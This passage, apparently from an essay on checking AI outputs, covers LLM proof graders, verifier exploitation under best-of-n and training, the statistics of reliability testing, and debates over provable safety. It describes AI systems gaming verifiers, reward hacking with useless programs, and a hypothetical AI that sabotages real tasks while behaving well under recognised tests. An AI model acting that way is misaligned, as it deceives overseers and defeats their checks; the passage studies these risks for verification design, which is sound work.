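
Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because experts can usually agree on whether a written proof is correct. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked model-written proofs as correct or incorrect and were unsure about fewer than 3 per cent of them. Models were poor graders at first. Early in 2025 Ivo Petrov and colleagues had two models grade attempts at that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the models gave credit for unjustified steps and inflated scores by a factor of up to 20.

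Later graders look much better, at least on average. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an automatic grader that marked 840 solutions by 14 models. Its average marks for each model had a correlation with the experts' averages of 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Each average covers many solutions, so marks that are too high and too low can cancel out. A grader could therefore rank the 14 models perfectly and still accept many wrong proofs. For this reason, the paper recommends using the grader alongside human checking when the result for an individual proof matters.

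Results for individual proofs are less impressive. In *RefGrader* (2025), models had to find all the errors in a competition proof and then mark it from 0 to 7 in a single reply. Their marks were better than chance but predicted the real scores poorly. *GTBench* (2026) compares a model judge with three experts on graduate-level graph theory. The model's agreement with the experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect, while two of the experts scored 0.52 and 0.57 with each other. By that measure, the model is about as reliable as another expert. On some topics, though, it named a different kind of error from the experts, and it may have trouble with subtly wrong definitions in long proofs.

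The judge in *GTBench* marked 82 per cent of GPT-5's proofs in one group as correct, and the experts marked 81 per cent. The totals would be the same if, in every hundred proofs, the judge had accepted ten wrong ones and rejected nine correct ones. A gate's designer needs to know the false-accept rate, the share of wrong proofs that the grader passes, for proofs written to deceive, which are a more informative test than honest mistakes. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that produces such proofs in large numbers by having a model repeatedly criticise and improve its own flawed argument.

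### A hundred attempts

Even a low false-accept rate becomes a problem when the generator can keep trying. Suppose a grader accepts 2 per cent of wrong proofs and a generator submits 100 wrong candidates, stopping when one passes. If the errors are independent, the grader rejects all of them with probability 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. A wrong proof gets through with probability

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 per cent.

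After 35 attempts, the chance that the checker has accepted at least one wrong proof is above one half. An exact checker accepts no wrong proofs, however many attempts the prover makes.

Real errors are rarely independent. If the 100 candidates used only ten different arguments, and the grader always gave the same verdict on the same argument, the chance of at least one getting past the grader would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. The risk is therefore lower with a generator that keeps making the same mistake. A generator that learns from each rejection can raise the chance well above 87 per cent, because it can vary whatever the grader objected to. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), which studies verifiers that check reasoning one step at a time, allows for this in its theory by letting each verdict influence what the generator offers next.

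Many AI systems make repeated attempts by design. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and a verifier picks the one it scores highest. How well this works depends on what share of the answers are right. Suppose a verifier accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 2 per cent of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer it accepts. If 90 per cent of the model's answers are right, only about 0.2 per cent of returned answers are wrong. If 1 per cent are right, 68 per cent of returned answers are wrong with the same verifier. Selection is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where people most want a stronger system's help.

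Kirchner and colleagues tested best-of-n with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem, and their verifiers picked a right solution more often in later rounds. This balance makes the rounds comparable, but it also makes picking a right solution easier than it would be on a problem where nearly every attempt fails.

Training puts more pressure on a verifier than selection does. If the verifier accepts 2 per cent of a million wrong answers during training, it rewards 20,000 mistakes. The model learns to make more mistakes of the same kind, so the false-accept rate rises as training continues. Kirchner and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by rewarding provers only for the verifier's score. The provers improved at first, but eventually fewer than 20 per cent of their answers were right, though the verifier still scored them highly. Retraining the verifier on those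 failures made the next attack take longer. After enough rounds, some of the larger verifiers withstood all 8,000 training steps of an attack, though a longer attack might still have succeeded.

A designer could try to make the grader good enough for repeated use. To keep the chance of a false acceptance below 1 per cent over 100 independent attempts, the grader must accept no more than about one wrong proof in 10,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would mean testing the grader on about 30,000 wrong proofs and finding that it rejects them all. Experts would have to confirm that each proof is wrong. The proofs would also have to resemble what the generator will submit later, which is hard to ensure if the generator is more capable than anyone who wrote the test.

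Limiting the attempts takes less effort. A system can use one verifier to train the generator and choose among candidates, and a separate one for the gate. If the gate's verifier checks only one candidate per problem and the generator gets no feedback from it, the generator can't be trained to exploit its errors. The chance that the gate's verifier accepts a wrong candidate then stays near 2 per cent, provided that the two verifiers don't make the same mistakes.

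## Testing and observation: outputs whose correctness depends on facts about the world

A checker can examine every line of a proof or a program, but whether a drug dose is safe may depend on the patient's kidneys, which the checker can't examine.

Suppose an AI system recommends a steady infusion of 8 milligrams of a drug per hour. The drug is toxic above 2 milligrams per litre of blood. In a standard model, the concentration settles at the infusion rate divided by the clearance, which is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. The recommendation makes two claims:

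- in the model, this infusion keeps the concentration at or below 2 whenever the clearance is at least 4 litres per hour;
- the model fits this patient, whose clearance is at least 4.

Lean can prove the claim about the model, because 8/4 = 2 and a higher clearance only lowers the result. But if the patient has kidney disease and clears 2.5 litres per hour, the concentration will reach 3.2. The proof is still valid, since it covers only clearances of at least 4, and the kernel accepts it whichever patient it is used for. A generator could even have chosen 4 because it made the proof work.

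Letting the generator add several premises is even worse, because they can contradict each other. "The clearance is at least 4" and "the clearance is at most 3" are contradictory, so together they imply that any dose is safe. The user therefore has to settle the premises before the generator writes a proof, and then find evidence for each one.

A bridge design has the same two parts. The proof that its beams can carry the load assumes a certain steel strength, soil type and maximum lorry weight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a proof covers a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not the product itself. Structural engineers allow for errors in the description by making a beam stronger than the calculation requires. Software has no obvious equivalent, because it usually fails on a particular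 combination of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. A safety margin can therefore protect the patient from a small error in the clearance, but not from a bug in the infusion pump's software.

### What can stand in for a certificate of fact

A gate that needs a fact about the world has to consult an oracle, such as a laboratory, and its users have to trust that oracle. The table compares four kinds of evidence.

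| Evidence | What users must trust | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed measurement | The instrument, the person who took the sample and the holder of the signing key | One measurement | Minutes to days |
| Replicated experiment | That the laboratories don't share an error or a reason to mislead | A full experiment for each laboratory | Weeks to years |
| Statistical bound | That the trials resemble real use, and that someone judges each result correctly | Ten times as many trials for a failure rate ten times lower | The length of a trial times the number of trials, less if many run at once |
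| Prediction scored later | Whoever records the prediction and the outcome | Little beyond keeping the record | Until the outcome arrives |

A laboratory instrument can attach a digital signature to each reading, and the gate can then confirm in milliseconds that the holder of the key signed exactly that number. But signing protects a reading only after the instrument has taken it. The signature will still be valid if a nurse drew blood from the wrong patient or if the instrument needs recalibrating. A generator that controls the laboratory's robots could also contaminate the sample without access to the key.

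Replication guards against errors in a single laboratory. If each of two laboratories wrongly confirms a false claim 5 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will do so one time in 400. As with proof checkers, a shared source of error, such as one bad batch of chemicals, can remove most of this benefit. The user also needs to know how many experiments were run. A generator that runs 20 experiments at the same 5 per cent error rate has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false confirmation, and might report only that one.

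Scoring predictions requires a rule that rewards honest probabilities. One such rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, stating 70 per cent gives an average score of 0.21, stating 50 per cent gives 0.25, and stating 100 per cent gives 0.30. A long record of good scores is some reason to trust a generator's next prediction. But a prediction that a bridge will stand for a century can't be scored before the gate has to accept or reject it.

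### How many trials a failure rate requires

Testing can produce evidence before release. Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the others. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials to bring that probability down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p.

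The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below one in a thousand. Supporting a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion failure-free trials, or 95 years at one trial per second. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials in total instead of 3/p.

The 95 per cent figure applies to the test, not to any particular system. Of a hundred systems that each fail once in a thousand trials, about five would pass the 3,000-trial test.

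In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied such numbers to aircraft. They considered a system allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

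The requirement is strict because airlines fly many aircraft for many years. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a critical system that fails once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Repairing faults during the test doesn't shorten it nearly enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers removed a program's bugs one at a time. The program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, researchers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar slowdown in tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the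 total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated average time between failures. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, so later ones take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less.

The amount of testing a system needs depends more on how many decisions it makes than on how many hours it runs. Butler and Finelli calculated test times for systems with different input rates, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second. For the same ten-hour requirement, a system with ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing, one with an input every hour needs 32 years, and one with an input every day needs 16 months. A gate that handles only a few important outputs may therefore need much less testing time, although slower systems usually take longer to process each input. Someone also has to decide whether each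 answer is right, and testing a drug dose requires a patient for each trial.

### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini also analysed the problem from the standpoint of an observer who starts with no opinion about a system. After watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance that it runs for another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

For t = t₀ this is one half, so even odds of surviving the next billion hours require a billion hours of testing. An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence needs less testing, but most of the final confidence must then come from those reasons. In one of their examples, the requirement is even odds of surviving a million hours and the testers have only a thousand hours, so the observer must already believe roughly what the test is supposed to show.

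A generator's good record may justify some confidence in its next project. If all n previous projects succeeded and users know nothing else about the generator, the same kind of calculation puts the next project's chance of success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten sound bridge designs, the eleventh would have an 11/12 chance of being sound. That record is useful for choosing a designer, but it leaves a one-in-twelve chance of a bad bridge.

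Faster computers have since made it practical to simulate far more trials, but in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and found its basic message still valid. With billions of simulated trials, the main doubts are about the simulator and the test oracle, which decides whether each result is correct. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the tester needs twice as many trials, but if it always misses one kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal that kind.

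Reliability requirements also rose during those years. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed at most one failure in ten million demands, and the system for a proposed later reactor at most one in a billion. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest safety level, but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

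Formal proof avoids these difficulties only for the logical part of a claim. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that someone had "proved" turned out to be false in practice. Without such figures, users can't say how much confidence a proof about a physical system should add.

### Systems that recognise a test

The 3/n rule holds only if the trials are a random sample of real use. A capable generator can deliberately break that condition. Suppose an AI system sabotages every task it takes to be real and behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it mistakes one test in 10,000 for real use, it has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests in a trial. If it passes, the tester reports a failure rate below one in a thousand, although the rate in use is close to 100 per cent.

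An output can also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the software.

A gate can make tests harder to recognise by drawing them from real work. The generator submits a batch of outputs, and the gate then picks some at random for people to test thoroughly before it releases any. Because the gate chooses after the submission, the generator can't treat the tested outputs differently, though an output that can detect testing could still behave differently during the test. If 3,000 random outputs from a large batch all pass, then with 95 per cent confidence at most about one in a thousand outputs in the batch is faulty. But a sample of that size would almost certainly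 miss a single harmful output among a million.

Conditions can also change without any deception. Suppose doctors try a dosing rule on 3,000 patients, 30 of them over eighty, and nobody has an overdose. For patients like those in the trial, the overdose rate is probably below one in a thousand. For the over-eighties alone, the 30 cases show only that the rate is probably below about 10 per cent. A hospital that treats mainly people over eighty can't rely on the lower figure. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that no method could predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

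### Dickson and Omohundro

These limits are central to a dispute about Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to govern physical devices with proofs. In 2024 Andrew Dickson objected that nobody has proved that any engineered system now in use behaves safely in the physical world, although such proofs would be extremely valuable. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of its landing computer for errors, but the tool's guarantee did not cover defective transistors or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

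He thinks the models needed for the most serious threats are out of reach. To prove a new virus harmless, he argues, scientists would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Such a simulation also needs measurements to start from. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the map took up 1,400 terabytes. A map of the whole brain at that resolution would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes.

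Dickson also points out that a valid proof about a machine doesn't show that the actual machine in the laboratory matches its description. Someone has to keep inspecting it for altered wiring and hidden circuits.

Steve Omohundro agreed with most of these points but drew a different conclusion. He replied that physicists have a theory that correctly predicts every experiment at everyday energies, and that a proof need not simulate anything. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a weight on an ideal spring can move, and one can prove that limit without calculating the weight's path. He also noted that engineers have reliable rules for building bridges. An AI system could design a bridge and prove in Lean that the design follows those rules.

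The argument from physics is weak, because knowing the laws doesn't supply the starting measurements or make the calculation feasible. Another participant pointed out a different weakness in the bridge example, which is that design rules work partly because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. An AI system trying to make it collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule but fails for a reason the rules don't cover. Omohundro accepts that today's rules probably wouldn't withstand such an adversary and wants AI systems to help develop stronger ones.

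He gave an example of how an attacker can exploit a false premise. Proofs about software normally assume that computer memory keeps whatever a program stores in it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until bits flip in neighbouring cells. A proof about the software would still be logically correct, but the attacker would have made its premise false.

Omohundro is more convincing about DNA synthesis. He proposes a machine that would make only sequences that a responsible authority had approved and digitally signed, and that would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. A small checker can confirm a signature quickly, and it needs neither a proof that the sequence is harmless nor Dickson's simulated human body. The authority still has to judge which sequences are safe and may get some wrong, and inspectors still have to confirm that each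 machine enforces the rule. The scheme would also block harmless sequences not yet approved, but that seems an acceptable drawback for machines that could otherwise make smallpox.

In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of part of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about possible mid-air collisions. Their model assumed that aircraft follow the system's instructions and have no mechanical faults. The proof therefore covers the instructions, but it relies on pilots to follow them and mechanics to keep the aircraft working.

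### Conservative models with stated uncertainty

Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed the guaranteed safe AI framework, answer objections like Dickson's by building uncertainty into the world model. The model includes a probability where data support one and a range of possibilities elsewhere, and the proof has to cover every possibility in that range.

For the infusion, suppose the doctor knows only that the patient's clearance lies between 3 and 7 litres per hour. The highest rate that is provably safe across this range is 6 milligrams per hour, which gives the limiting concentration of 2 when clearance is 3. If the drug works only at a concentration of 1 or more, a patient with a clearance of 7 needs at least 7 milligrams per hour. No rate is provably both safe and effective across the range, so the gate rejects them all. If a blood test narrows the range to between 4 and 5, any rate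 from 5 to 8 milligrams per hour is provably safe and effective.

Caution of this kind makes a false premise less likely, but the range is still a premise. The total risk obeys

P(harm) ≤ P(premise false) + P(harm if premise true).

If the patient's clearance has a 1 per cent chance of lying outside the range, and the chance of harm inside it is one in a billion, the bound on the risk of harm is 1.0000001 per cent. Improving the proof would make almost no difference, but a better blood test could reduce the risk substantially.

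Safeguarded AI, a programme funded by the British government research agency ARIA, takes this approach. In the programme's thesis, David Dalrymple asks for a quantified limit, not necessarily zero, on the probability of failure. A defender of the approach made this point in objection to Dickson, who had described its advocates as seeking certainty. Dickson answered that even a 1 per cent chance of a DNA synthesiser producing a pathogen would be unacceptable. He also suspects that a model would need nearly as much detail to give 50 per cent confidence as to give 100 per cent.

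That exchange drew on the programme's aims, not its results. To settle the question, the programme would have to state a limit on a physical system's failure rate in advance and then count the failures in use. By the 3/n rule, confirming a limit of one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Support for a lower limit would have to come mainly from the model.

### Rewards settled by outcomes

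Outcomes can also improve a generator over time. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) propose that an AI system state each step of its reasoning as a claim with a probability. A learned model scores the claims immediately, and real outcomes later correct that model. The name refers to proof-carrying code, but most of these claims would have no proof, and users would have to wait to see whether they come true.

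In their most realistic experiment, they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write short Python programs and compared four sources of reward. Three of them used a simple model that scored each program from its text, without running it. The table gives average scores near the end of training.

| Source of the reward | Reward given | Score when run |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring model, never updated | 0.615 | 0.063 |
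| Scoring model, updated with another AI's judgements | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Scoring model, updated with real results from 10% of programs | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Running every program | 0.460 | 0.460 |

When the scoring model was never updated, the programs' real score rose to 0.617 and then collapsed, because the language model had learned to write very short, useless programs that the scoring model rated highly. Updating the scoring model with the real results of a tenth of the programs prevented most of the damage. Each source of reward was tested in only one training run, so the gap between the two updated versions could be partly chance.

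The proposal depends on a warning signal that did not work. The difference between predicted and actual outcomes was supposed to show when the scoring model was becoming unreliable. Reddy M and Karmakar had predicted a correlation of at least 0.5 between this signal and the amount by which the scoring model overrated programs, but they found a correlation of 0.06. They registered their criteria in advance and reported this and several other failures, which makes their positive results more credible.

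Another experiment suggests that a generator can mislead a judge without intending to. The researchers took 32 ordinary attempts at each programming problem and picked the one that an AI judge overrated most. On average, the judge overrated these programs by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers instead asked a model to write deceptive programs, most were correct, and the judge underrated them.

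In these experiments, "reality" is always a program running on a computer, which gives a result in seconds. None of them involved medical treatments or physical load tests, so they don't show that the method works when outcomes take years. Reddy M and Karmakar also acknowledge that their method shifts trust instead of removing it. Users have to trust the equipment that measures outcomes and the rules for choosing which claims to test. A generator might tamper with the equipment, delay bad results, make only easy predictions, or change the world to make its predictions come true.

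The method could supply a gate with a better generator or scoring model, but it can't certify an output whose outcome nobody has observed. Even the scoring model updated with real results scored programs 0.13 too high on average near the end of training.

### When checking a fact costs less than discovering it

Some facts take as much work to check as to discover. If an AI system reports that a patient's clearance is 5 litres per hour, the doctor can check this only by measuring it again. If it claims that no compound in a library of a million blocks a certain enzyme, a chemist with no theory to rule compounds out has to test them all. A claim that a coating lasts 50 years takes 50 years to confirm directly. Engineers can heat the coating to age it faster, but their conclusion then also depends on a model of how heat affects ageing.

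Checking a claim takes much less work than discovering it when discovery requires a long search and the claim specifies exactly where to look. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet. In Berlin, Johann Galle pointed a telescope at that part of the sky and found Neptune within about an hour, less than one degree from the predicted position, without needing to check the calculation.

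Drug discovery offers the same advantage. If one molecule in 10,000 blocks an enzyme, a chemist who tests molecules at random needs 10,000 tests on average to find one. If an AI system names a molecule, the chemist can test only that one. Suppose the test gives a false positive for 1 per cent of molecules that don't block the enzyme. Screening 10,000 molecules would produce about 100 false positives for the chemist to sort out. If the named molecule doesn't work, three tests with independent errors would all give false positives only one time in a million.

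That saving applies only to testing whether the molecule blocks the enzyme. Doctors also need to know what it does to people, and a safety trial takes just as long whether a chemist or an AI system proposed the drug. To show that a serious side effect affects fewer than one patient in a thousand, a trial still needs about 3,000 patients with no cases among them. An AI system can reduce the total cost by proposing fewer drugs that fail. If one candidate in five succeeds instead of one in ten, a company needs half as many trials for each successful drug.
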